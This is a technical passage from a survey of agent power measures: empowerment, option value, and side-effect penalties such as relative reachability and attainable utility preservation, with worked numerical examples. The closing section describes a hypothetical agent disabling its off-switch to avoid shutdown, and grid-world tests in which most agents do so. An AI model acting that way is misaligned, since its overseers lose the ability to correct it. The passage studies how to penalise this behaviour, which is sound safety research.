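Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then varied how consistently the active-inference agent took its best action. As it became more consistent, it lived longer but moved around less. The entropy of the squares it visited fell from 2.7 to 0.7 nats (natural-log units), equivalent to going from about 15 equally used squares to two. At a setting where the two agents had similar lifespans and were similarly unpredictable, the occupancy agent made 13.3 trips between the sources per thousand steps and the active-inference agent made 3.8. The active-inference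 agent did not match the occupancy agent's coverage of the grid at any setting.

The comparison favours the occupancy agent partly because it scores the agents on coverage, which is close to what that agent maximises. Moreno-Bote is also one of the principle's inventors. The comparison also measures only the agents' behaviour. The active-inference agent could have walked to the other corner at any time, so on the dispositional view, staying at home did not reduce its power.

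The two theories may also differ less than they seem to. Kiefer (2025) argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that the maximum occupancy principle contains a hidden survival constraint, and Mylonas and Moreno-Bote agree that avoiding death plays a similar role in both theories. Active inference states the preference for survival openly, while in the maximum occupancy principle it comes from the modeller's decision to give a dead agent only one action. If every state, including death, had nine actions, an agent that maximised action entropy would have no reason to eat.

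## Empowerment: measuring what an agent can choose

Path entropy includes variety that comes from chance, and action entropy includes choices that change nothing. Empowerment includes a choice only as far as it shows up in what happens afterwards. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the measure in 2005, and Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, restate it as

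Eₙ(s) = max I(A; Sₙ | s)

A is a sequence of n actions starting in state s, and Sₙ is the state n steps later. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the action sequences. Empowerment is the largest number of bits of information that the later state could contain about the actions.

Engineers call such a maximum a *channel capacity*, because it is also the most information that a noisy telephone line can carry. Suppose the agent wants to send a message to a friend who sees only the outcome. In the Doors room, they could agree in advance on a different message for each of the four places, so each visit would transmit 2 bits. In the Dice room, the friend would see one of 16 outcomes but learn nothing about which button the agent pressed.

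The receiver is normally the agent itself. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, point out that empowerment covers only influence the agent's sensors can detect. This makes no difference in the four rooms, because the agent sees every outcome.

### Variety minus noise

Written out for actions and later states, the formula for mutual information is

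I(A; Sₙ | s) = H(Sₙ | s) − H(Sₙ | A, s)

The first term is the variety of future states. The second is the variety that remains once you know the actions, which can only come from chance. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) explains that an agent scores highly on this difference if it can reach many different states by actions with predictable results.

| Room | Variety of outcomes (bits) | Variety left once the button is known (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
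|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dice | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Long-shot | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Sand | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The 0.06 bits is the average amount of information the outcome gives about which button the agent pressed. If the agent presses all four buttons equally often, its choice has an entropy of 2 bits. The dull outcome is equally likely after every button, so it gives no information about the choice. A special outcome can follow only one button, so it identifies the button and gives all 2 bits. Special outcomes occur 3% of the time, so the average is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 bits. Favouring some buttons would lower the entropy of the choice, and therefore the average.

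So the Long-shot room gets 3% of the Doors room's score. But empowerment isn't always proportional to reliability. Suppose a machine lays a coin with the chosen side up nine times in ten, and the other side up the rest of the time. Its user has 0.53 bits of empowerment, well below nine tenths of a bit, because the friend can't tell the failures from the successes. If the machine always laid the coin with the wrong side up, the user would have a full bit, since they could get either side by pressing the button for the opposite one.

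Subtracting the second term removes most of the problems noise caused earlier. A window that shows one of 20 equally likely kinds of weather raised the Doors room's path entropy from 2 bits to 6.32, but it adds 4.32 bits to both terms, so empowerment stays at 2. On the nine-square floor, disconnecting the controls left every count of futures unchanged, but it reduces empowerment to zero. The one-in-a-billion gust of wind, which gave every square the same path count, lowers the centre's one-step empowerment by less than a ten-millionth of a bit.

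Empowerment also fits the dispositional view of power, since someone who always goes to the garden still has 2 bits of empowerment in the Doors room.

Subtracting the effects of chance does not lower the Sand room's score, because the agent has perfect control over 1,024 arrangements of the sand. Empowerment still ranks the room far above the Doors room, even though nobody cares how the sand is arranged.

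### Equality with the count in a deterministic world

When nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the end-state count. Ji and colleagues give a short proof of this result, which they credit to Salge and colleagues:

1. Each action sequence leads to one certain state. Once you know the actions, no uncertainty remains, so the second term is zero and the mutual information is just H(Sₙ | s).
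2. If the agent can reach R different states in n steps, this entropy is at most log₂ R, the value for equally likely outcomes.
3. The agent can reach that maximum. It picks one action sequence for each reachable state and gives each of these sequences the probability 1/R.

So Eₙ(s) = log₂ R. On the dry nine-square floor, the one-step empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits at the centre and log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits in a corner. With four or more steps, empowerment is log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits everywhere.

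Empowerment therefore shares some weaknesses of the end-state count. If a robot can choose among forty places in a factory to fall and break, all forty outcomes add to its empowerment before it falls. But once it breaks, its empowerment is zero because nothing it does makes any difference, so a robot that seeks states with high empowerment will avoid falling.

### Finding the best mix of actions

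Calculating empowerment requires finding the action probabilities that maximize the mutual information. Jung and colleagues show why one can't just make all actions equally likely. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to the same state and the last leads to a different one. If the agent chose evenly, it would nearly always end up in the first state, and the mutual information would be only 0.08 bits. But the agent can choose between two states. If it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information is 1 bit, which is the empowerment.

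The standard method for finding the maximum is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972. It relies on a measure of how much an action's results stand out from the average:

d(a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) log₂ [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)]

P(s′ | s) is the overall probability of the later state s′ when the agent uses its current mix of actions. (The quantity d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared as the penalty for departing from a default policy.) The algorithm works as follows:

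1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. Calculate d for each sequence.
3. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the average of d, which is the current estimate of empowerment, stops changing.

With the 100 actions, one round is enough. The common result has a probability of 0.99, so each of the 99 similar actions gets a factor of 1/0.99. The unusual result has a probability of 0.01, so the action that leads to it gets a factor of 100. After rescaling, the 99 actions have a combined probability of ½, and the unusual action has the other ½.

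Jung and colleagues work through a slightly harder case with three states and two actions, A and D. In state 1, A keeps the agent there with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to state 2. D moves it to state 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise to state 3. In state 2, A always keeps the agent there and D always moves it to state 3. The agent cannot leave state 3.

Over two steps from state 1, there are four action sequences:

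| Sequence | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Ends in state 3 | Probability at the start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 | 25% | 32% | 36% |
| A, D | 0 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 25% | 17% | 0% |
| D, A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 25% | 18% | 22% |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 33% | 42% |

The algorithm drops "A, D" because it is just a less dependable way than "D, A" to reach state 2. The estimate rises from 0.95 bits to 1.12 bits. Jung and colleagues express such results as an equivalent number of perfectly distinct choices, which here rises from 1.93 to 2.17. They calculated this number for up to five steps:

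| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, equal probabilities | 1.70 | 1.93 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.38 |
| State 1, best probabilities | 1.71 | 2.17 | 2.10 | 2.05 | 2.02 |
| State 2, equal probabilities | 2 | 1.75 | 1.45 | 1.26 | 1.14 |
| State 2, best probabilities | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

State 3 scores 1, or zero bits, at every sequence length. In state 2 the agent can always choose between staying and leaving, so its empowerment is constant. But only one of the 32 five-step sequences keeps the agent in state 2, so if all sequences are equally likely, the score falls towards 1 as they get longer.

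The end-state count for state 1 is 3 at every horizon, since all three states are always possible. Empowerment peaks at two steps and then declines, because each step the agent tries to stay in state 1, it has a one in ten chance of slipping out, and over more steps it is less likely to remain there. In the long run, the agent can dependably choose only between the other two states.

In a larger example, Jung and colleagues mapped the three-step empowerment of a taxi on a five-by-five grid with some inner walls. The taxi can move, pick up a passenger and drop the passenger off. Empowerment was generally high in the middle and low in the corners, but a waiting passenger raised it at the passenger's square and up to two squares away, because from there the taxi could reach the passenger and pick them up within three steps. When the taxi carried a passenger, empowerment rose around the destination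 in the same way. It was therefore higher around the places that matter for the taxi's job, although the calculation used no information about the job. Jung and colleagues say the increase around the destination was partly due to the simulation's rule that delivering a passenger sends the taxi back to the centre.

### Plans that react to what happens

In the 2005 definition, the agent commits to all its actions at the start, which can understate its control. Suppose a light first turns red or green at random, and the agent then presses one of two buttons. If the light is red, the left button leads to the garden and the right one to the kitchen. If it is green, the rooms are swapped. The final state records only the room. An agent that has to choose its button before seeing the light cannot influence which room it reaches, so its empowerment is zero. If the agent can look first, it can always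 reach the room it wants and should score 1 bit.

Ji and colleagues therefore replace action sequences with *skills*. A skill is a policy that can react to each new state, such as "go to the garden, whatever the light does". Empowerment is then the most information that the later state could reveal about which skill the agent is using. The change makes no difference in a deterministic world, where the agent can predict everything it will see.

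They also separate two quantities that researchers sometimes treat as one. *Potential* empowerment is the capacity itself, which depends on the best skills an agent could have. *Effective* empowerment is the information that a particular set of skills actually transmits. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to a mountaintop where many trails lead down and stays there, while a hiker with high effective empowerment walks down a different trail each time.

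An agent's effective empowerment can be low because it lacks skills or because it doesn't use the ones it has. A novice with a Rubik's cube has high potential empowerment, since the right sequence of turns can produce any arrangement, but the skills the novice has learned might transmit only a few bits. So effective empowerment can reflect what an agent knows how to do, but only if the agent has had a reason to show its skills.

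### How far ahead to look

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and ignores how much the agent cares about later steps. Empowerment doesn't always settle on one value as the horizon grows. For example, an agent might start in a hall with four side rooms and have to change rooms at every step. It can be in any of the four side rooms after an odd number of steps but only in the hall after an even number, so its empowerment alternates between 2 bits and zero.

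A long horizon can also make empowerment useless. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, found that on one of their grids, 32-step empowerment was nearly the same everywhere because the agent had time to reach almost any square from any other. They propose *discounted empowerment*, which adds up the values for all horizons and gives longer ones less weight:

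E₁(s) + λE₂(s) + λ²E₃(s) + …

The discount factor λ is usually below 1, and the sum stops at the length of the task. On the nine-square floor with λ = 0.95, the centre leads a corner by 0.74 bits at the first step, 0.56 at the second and 0.15 at the third. Later steps add the same amount to both, so the centre's total lead stays at about 1.45 bits however long the task lasts. In the hall with side rooms, the sum converges because the later swings shrink.

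Ji and colleagues use a random stopping time instead. After each step the agent continues with probability γ, and the measure uses the state where the agent stops. If γ is the agent's own discount factor, the measure accounts for how much the agent cares about the future, which empowerment has been criticized for ignoring. Both versions still require choosing a number, but Schneider and colleagues report that their results depended strongly on the choice of a fixed horizon and hardly at all on λ.

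Turner and colleagues also object that empowerment ignores the route an agent takes, and discounting doesn't answer this objection. Suppose a traveller can take either of two trains, which stop for lunch in different towns and arrive in the evening in different cities. On one railway, passengers have to stay on the train they boarded, while on another they can change trains at lunch. Both railways offer two towns at lunchtime and two cities in the evening, so the traveller has 1 bit of empowerment at each horizon on either one. But only the second lets her choose the town and the city independently.

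Discounted empowerment gives the two railways the same score because it is a weighted sum of terms that are equal for both. Using a random stopping time also gives them the same score, because a friend who sees the traveller at one random moment learns at most 1 bit about her plans, whether or not she could have changed trains.

The path count does distinguish the railways, because the first offers two routes and the second four. Turner and colleagues accept that one could adjust empowerment to reflect paths too, by measuring the information between actions and whole trajectories. In a deterministic world, this would equal the logarithm of the number of trajectories, so an agent shuttling between two connecting rooms would again gain one bit at every step. To prevent this, they suggest considering only policies that always take the same action in the same state. But they think their own measure,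 POWER, suits such problems better because it is based on how well the agent can do.

### Estimating it in larger environments

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the results of every action sequence. With five actions and ten steps there are nearly 10 million sequences, and the version that Jung and colleagues use takes time proportional to the square of that number. They usually looked only three or five steps ahead in their experiments.

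Continuous states, such as the position and speed of a pole on a cart, cause another problem. Without noise, nearly every action leads to a slightly different state, so all actions count as perfectly distinct and empowerment is at its maximum everywhere. Jung and colleagues avoid this by adding a little artificial noise, which can be interpreted as the limited precision of the agent's sensors or movements. The amount of noise determines how different two states must be to count as distinct, just as the level of detail does when counting states.

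Jung and colleagues estimated empowerment from random samples of what each action might do, and in some experiments the agent also had to learn a model of its environment. Agents that always moved towards higher empowerment could balance a pole and ended up close to the states that engineers usually set as goals. They acknowledge that all the tasks were of a kind that favours the measure, in which the aim is to keep a system "alive" and a wrong move leaves the agent with no influence.

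Belikov describes a cheaper method that works backwards. One trains a model, q, to guess which action the agent took from the states before and after it. The estimate is the average of

log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability with which the agent's policy takes the action. In the Long-shot room, an agent that presses the buttons evenly has π = ¼. After the dull outcome, the best possible guess is also ¼, so the difference is zero. After a special outcome, the model can be certain, and the difference is 2 bits. The average is 0.97 × 0 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 bits, as before.

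Guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the next state, because only a few actions could have caused a given change, while many states could come next. On average, the estimate never exceeds the true empowerment. It falls short if the model's guesses are inaccurate or the policy isn't the best mix of actions, so a low estimate may only mean that more training is needed.

Many methods that teach agents a range of skills maximise quantities like this, which Ji and colleagues identify as effective empowerment. As far as they know, nobody has yet maximised potential empowerment at scale in complex continuous environments.

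Schneider and colleagues trained agents to maximise discounted empowerment on small grids, where they could calculate it directly. The agents first learned to seek out squares with high discounted empowerment, and then to reach particular goal squares. With REINFORCE, a basic learning algorithm, they learned their goals faster than either agents that started from scratch or agents first trained on the mix of actions that achieves the capacity at each square, without seeking out better squares. With PPO, a more advanced algorithm, this initial training made no clear difference. Schneider and colleagues expect larger benefits in complex environments, but leave that to future work.

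### Empowered states as central states

Researchers had often noticed that empowerment is highest in central positions, such as the centre of a grid or a doorway. Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper waiting in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this idea that also holds in random environments.

Each policy gives the agent a probability distribution over future states. Take all the distributions the agent could produce from its present state, and look for a central distribution q whose distance from the farthest of them is as small as possible. That smallest distance is the agent's potential empowerment:

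E(s) = min over q of [ max over p of D(p ‖ q) ]

Here p is any distribution the agent can produce, and D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the Doors room, the central distribution gives each door a probability of ¼, and the distribution for going through any particular door is 2 bits away from it. In the Dice room, all policies produce the same distribution, so the distance is zero. In the Long-shot room, the four buttons produce slightly different distributions, each 0.06 bits from their average.

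An empowered state is therefore central because the agent's choices there can lead to widely different futures, and it needn't be central on a map. Ji and colleagues show this on a grid where a key gives access to squares that are otherwise closed. An agent that sought potential empowerment started at the bottom, went to the top to fetch the key, and then moved to the centre. On two other grids, a wall with a narrow opening separated two areas. The opening was in the centre of the first grid and in a corner of the second. With γ at 0.5, so that the agent looked only a step or so ahead, empowerment was highest in the opening on the first grid but in the middle of each area on the second. With γ at 0.95, it was highest around the opening on both grids, because the agent could quickly reach either side from there.

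Ji and colleagues also prove that empowerment measures how many attempts an agent saves by committing to a choice. An agent that picks doors at random in the Doors room needs four attempts on average to reach the garden, while an agent that chooses the garden door needs one. The saving is log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 bits.

### Does empowerment help with unknown goals?

Salge and colleagues suggested that seeking empowerment would produce behaviour useful for many different goals. To test this mathematically, Ji and colleagues give every state a random reward from a bell curve centred on zero. The agent learns the rewards and then uses whichever of its skills has the highest expected reward. Its *adaptation*, J, is the average of that highest value over all possible sets of rewards. If an agent's skills all have the same effect, they all have the same expected reward, which averages to zero over the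 possible sets, so its adaptation is zero.

For a finite number of states, they prove that

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), where c ≈ 0.8

I is the information, in nats, that the agent's skills transmit about the future state. So adaptation is at least about half of I, or about a third of the same information measured in bits. An agent with high empowerment, and skills that achieve it, will do reasonably well on average when it learns its goal.

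The guarantee can be far below the true value. Ji and colleagues make the variance of the rewards equal to the number of states, so that dividing states more finely doesn't change the result. With these rewards, the adaptation possible in the Doors room, which has four outcomes, is about 2.06, and the guarantee is 0.69. In the Sand room, they are about 104 and 3.4. Ji and colleagues also found that the guarantee gets looser as the number of options grows, and tighter as the agent's control over a fixed set of options improves.

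An agent with a higher guarantee also doesn't necessarily get a better result. In one of their examples, an agent can choose between two final states with certainty, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Another agent can aim at any of three final states, hits its target 77% of the time, and otherwise lands in one of the other two. It has 0.57 bits of empowerment, but its adaptation is 0.95, compared with 0.80 for the first agent. This is partly because adding a third state widens the spread of rewards. If the spread were the same for both, the first agent would be very slightly ahead. But if the second agent then hit its target 80% of the time, it would be ahead again, with 0.66 bits of empowerment.

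The guarantee doesn't hold in continuous worlds. Suppose a robot can put a cup down in any of 1,024 distinct positions, all within a millimetre of one another, which gives it about 10 bits of empowerment. If rewards change only gradually from place to place, all these positions have nearly the same reward, so the robot gains almost nothing from the choice. Ji and colleagues prove that empowerment can be arbitrarily large even when the differences in reward are arbitrarily small.

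The guarantee also depends on treating all states alike. If some patterns of reward are more likely than others, empowerment can be high while adaptation is zero. In the proof, the agent can move with certainty to any of K final states, and the rewards vary only in ways that its choice of state can't affect. In the simplest case, all K states always have equal rewards.

An agent in the Sand room can choose among 1,024 arrangements, which gives it 10 bits of empowerment even if every arrangement is worth the same to everyone and the choice is therefore useless. Empowerment depends only on the transition probabilities, so it would also be 10 bits in a room with the same probabilities where each outcome was what somebody wanted most.

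## Option value: why it pays to keep choices available

People often pay to keep choices that they may never use. Economists explain this by valuing each option according to how likely it is to turn out to be the best one and how much better than the alternatives it would then be, so an option that could never be the best has no value.

Weisbrod (1964), in *Collective-consumption services of individual-consumption goods*, applied the idea to national parks, hospitals and urban transport. People use such services rarely and unpredictably, and restoring one after it has closed may be expensive or impossible. A healthy person may want a hospital nearby in case she needs it, but a hospital funded only by patients' fees collects nothing from her. It might therefore close even if people would together pay more than enough to keep it open. Weisbrod argued that a subsidy or public ownership could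 then be justified.

### Developing a valley

Later economists traced this kind of option value to risk aversion, which makes people willing to pay for a sort of insurance. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that even someone who cares only about average results has a reason to keep options open. Claude Henry published a similar argument about irreplaceable assets the same year. The OECD defines the resulting *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

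Suppose a government can develop a valley now, which pays 10, or wait. Preserving the valley will turn out to be worth 18 if a rare plant there yields a useful drug and 0 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Developing it later pays 8 in either case.

- If the government learns about the plant before it decides, it will preserve the valley in the good case and develop it in the bad one. Waiting is worth ½ × 18 + ½ × 8 = 13.
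- If it learns nothing, it has to choose between preserving the valley, worth 9 on average, and developing it for 8. Waiting is worth 9.

The quasi-option value is 13 − 9 = 4. It changes the decision, because waiting is better than developing now if the government will learn about the plant and worse if it won't.

The information improves the government's result by only 3, because without it the government would develop at once and get 10. The government therefore shouldn't pay 4 for it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that quasi-option value is distinct from this overall value of information but that one sets a bound on the other. In an all-or-nothing decision like this one, the overall value can't exceed the quasi-option value, because information that arrives later can't help a government that has already built.

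Investment theorists use "option value" to mean the benefit of being able to postpone a decision instead of having to make it now or never. That benefit is also 3 here. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how their approach relates to the one used in environmental economics.

The argument depends on how the government learns. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If only excavation would reveal what the valley contains, the government would learn nothing by waiting, and waiting would be worth 9 again. Irreversibility can also weigh against preservation. The OECD notes that spending can be irreversible too, as when a country builds a fishing fleet that has no other use. If preserving the valley required an expensive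 barrier that nobody could resell, the government would have a reason to put off building it.

### More options, or better ones

Now suppose the government could also later use the valley as a gravel pit, which is worth 7 whether or not the plant is useful, or as a reservoir, which is worth 12 if the plant is useless and nothing if it is useful.

| Uses available after learning | Number of uses | Value of waiting |
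|---|---|---|
| Preserve, develop | 2 | 13 |
| Preserve, develop, gravel pit | 3 | 13 |
| Preserve, develop, reservoir | 3 | 15 |

The gravel pit raises the count but not the value, because it is never the best use. The reservoir pays less on average (6 instead of 7) but adds 2 to the value of waiting, because it is the best use half the time.

An option's value also depends on how much the agent expects to learn. *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (Jones and Ostroy, 1984) formalises this connection and uses it to explain why people hold cash or delay investments they couldn't undo. Suppose the valley has its original two uses and the government will receive an imperfect report on the plant. If the report is right 55% of the time, it is useless. Even after bad news, preserving the valley is worth 0.45 × 18 = 8.1 on average, slightly more than the 8 from developing it then, so the government would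 preserve it after either report. If the report is right 75% of the time, waiting is worth ½ × 13.5 + ½ × 8 = 10.75. Waiting beats developing now only if the report is right more than two thirds of the time.

Keeping options open can leave the government worse off. If the plant has only a 10% chance of being useful, waiting is worth 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 8 = 9 if the government will learn for certain whether it is useful, and 8 if it will learn nothing. The quasi-option value is therefore 1, but the delay reduces the payoff from development by 2, so the government should develop at once. The same is true in the original case if guarding the empty valley in the meantime would cost more than 3. A government that maximised its number of options would wait in both cases.

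### Kreps's theorem

In the valley we knew the possible payoffs and their probabilities. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, started instead from how a person chooses an opportunity set, or menu, before picking an option from it. He asked when such choices look like those of somebody unsure of their own future tastes.

Suppose there are finitely many options and the person's ranking of menus is complete and transitive. The theorem requires two further conditions, which *Closure operators* (2022) calls desire for flexibility and ordinal submodularity:

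- *Desire for flexibility*: a menu is at least as good as any part of it. If B ⊆ A, then A ≽ B.
- *Ordinal submodularity*: if adding B to A brings no benefit, it still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways. If A ∼ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ∼ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

A ranking meets both conditions exactly when there is a finite list of possible tastes s, and a number u(x, s) for how much option x is worth under taste s, such that the person ranks menus by

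V(A) = Σₛ max u(x, s)

where each maximum is over the options x in A. The value of a menu is thus the worth of its best member under each possible taste, added up over all the tastes. POWER is a similar average of best outcomes, with reward functions in place of tastes.

We can treat the two cases in the valley as the tastes if we multiply each payoff by its probability. Preserving the valley contributes 9 in the good case and 0 in the bad one, and later development contributes 4 in each. The menu {preserve} scores 9, {develop} scores 8, and {preserve, develop} scores 9 + 4 = 13. Someone sure of their future taste would never value a pair of options more than the better of the two, but Kreps designed his theorem to allow for people who do.

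The formula implies the second condition. Adding B to A can't lower any term in the sum, so if the total stays the same, every term must have stayed the same. This means that under every taste, A already contained something as good as the best of B. Adding C to the menu doesn't change that. The converse, that any ranking that meets the conditions has such a formula, is harder to prove.

Counting options is a special case in which each option has its own taste, under which that option is worth 1 and all others are worth 0. Each option on the menu then adds 1 to V. So counting suits an agent who will need one particular thing, has no idea which, and would find everything else useless. Pattanaik and Xu's axioms lead to the same ranking without using tastes. Nehring, in *Preference For Flexibility And Freedom Of Choice In A Savage Framework*, also connects preference for flexibility to freedom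 of choice, by treating freedom of choice as a sum over several attributes.

Kreps's formula doesn't show what a person believes, because it depends only on probability multiplied by worth. A 50% chance that an option is worth 18 has the same effect as a 10% chance that it is worth 90. Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, notes that standard versions of the theory can't separate tastes from beliefs, and tries to recover the beliefs by letting a person's choice of menu depend on observable circumstances. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, consider a richer set of menus and obtain a uniqueness result that Kreps's framework couldn't provide. They also allow people to violate the desire for flexibility by preferring commitment, as someone trying to stop smoking might want no cigarettes in the house.

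To apply option value to the four rooms, we have to assume something about what the agent will want. Suppose it will want one outcome, worth 1 to it. Depending on the room, that outcome is equally likely to be any of the four doors, any of the 16 dice outcomes or any of the four special outcomes in the Long-shot room. Suppose also that the agent never wants a particular arrangement of sand. The option value is then how much the agent gains by choosing a button after learning what it wants instead of before.

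| Room | Chance of success, choosing before | Chance of success, choosing after | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dice | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| Long-shot | 0.0075 | 0.03 | 0.0225 |
| Sand | – | – | 0 |

The Long-shot room gets 3% of the Doors room's score, as it did with empowerment. The Sand room now scores zero, but only because of our assumptions about what the agent wants.

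### Relative reachability

AI researchers have used similar reasoning to make agents more careful. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path if the designers forgot to mention vases. The designers can correct the reward function afterwards, but the vase stays broken. One remedy is to reduce the agent's reward whenever it destroys options, so that the designers don't have to list which ones matter.

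Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, first define how reachable state y is from state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, E is the average over chance, and the maximum is over policies. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, or equal to 1 if delay doesn't matter. If the agent never reaches y, γᴺ counts as zero.

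The penalty compares the agent's current state s with a *baseline* state b, such as the one in which it would now be if it had done nothing:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

The sum is over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. At each step, the agent's total reward is its ordinary reward minus β × d, where β sets how strong the penalty is. The agent may therefore still break eggs to make an omelette if the reward for the omelette is high enough.

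Discounting combines delay and improbability into a single number. With γ = 0.99, a state the agent is certain to reach in 70 steps if it tries counts about as much as one it has a single 50% chance of reaching in the next step. If a prisoner's lock has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each time he tries it, the street has a reachability of about one in ten million for him, so giving him the key correctly counts as a large increase.

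Without discounting, R is the probability of *ever* reaching the state. The prisoner would eventually get out by trying the lock forever, so the street has a reachability of 1 and having the key doesn't increase it. In a deterministic world, the undiscounted penalty is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can, so every lost state counts equally.

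Krakovna and colleagues also explain why penalising a fall in empowerment wouldn't be enough. If an agent destroys a vase but gains access to other states, it may be able to reach as many states as before, so its empowerment may not fall. Relative reachability still counts the loss, because gains elsewhere don't cancel it.

They tested the penalty in three small grid worlds. In the first, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, and the agent should leave it alone. In the second, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the third, it has to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. The results for discounted relative reachability depended on the baseline:

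| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Took the sushi off the belt | Saved the vase | Avoided the corner |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Left the sushi alone | Saved the vase, then put it back to break | Avoided the corner |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its last action | Left the sushi alone | Saved the vase | Avoided the corner |

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi to stop someone else from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. With the second baseline, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so putting it back made the world match the baseline again and ended the continuing penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the third baseline, combined with a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing afterwards,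 so that the penalty also covers delayed damage.

These experiments were only proofs of concept. An agent with no penalty did well in the sushi and vase worlds, so they mainly test whether a penalty causes new problems. Krakovna and colleagues also picked the β that gave the best average performance for each penalty in each world. Their reachability estimates assumed a deterministic world, so the experiments didn't test how the penalty handles chance.

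Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. Suppose a driverless car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing. It would then get no penalty for spilling coffee inside the car, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. They give the agent a set of *auxiliary* reward functions in addition to its main one, R. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

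Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s), where Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

For example, suppose two auxiliary goals have values of 10 and 6 if the agent does nothing. Breaking a vase reduces the first to 2 and doesn't affect the second. The penalty is 8 and the scale is 16, so the agent loses half of λ.

Because Q is an expected value, a 3% chance of a reward adds only 3% of that reward's value, and discounting reduces the value of later rewards. Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability is closely related to attainable utility preservation. If each auxiliary goal is to reach one particular state, and the agent can collect each reward only once, the Q values measure reachability. The remaining difference is that relative reachability penalises only losses, while attainable utility preservation also penalises gains.

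Turner and colleagues penalise gains in options as well as losses, which seems strange from the point of view of option value, since extra options do no harm to somebody who can ignore them. Their reason is that the designers need options too. If an agent about to be switched off disables the switch, it gains the ability to pursue almost any goal, while its designers lose the ability to correct it. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains can also discourage desirable changes.

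Turner and colleagues compared several agents in five grid worlds, using 30 randomly generated auxiliary reward functions. A tick means the best available outcome.

| Agent | Box | Person in the way | Off-switch | Vase | Moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability, "never acted" baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |
| Attainable utility, losses only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
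| Attainable utility, one step ahead | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Attainable utility, full version | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The agent that compared its options only one step ahead failed the off-switch test because it had two steps in which to disable the switch before the shutdown. If it did nothing at the first step, it could still disable the switch at the second, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. With a discount factor of 0.996 and an auxiliary goal of staying switched on, the penalty for disabling it immediately would be 1 instead of 250. The full version looked nine steps ahead and assumed that the agent did nothing after its first action, so it compared staying on with being off.

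Turner and colleagues think relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The results are therefore stronger evidence for those two choices than for using auxiliary goals instead of states. But auxiliary goals are more practical because the agent doesn't have to calculate reachability between every pair of states.

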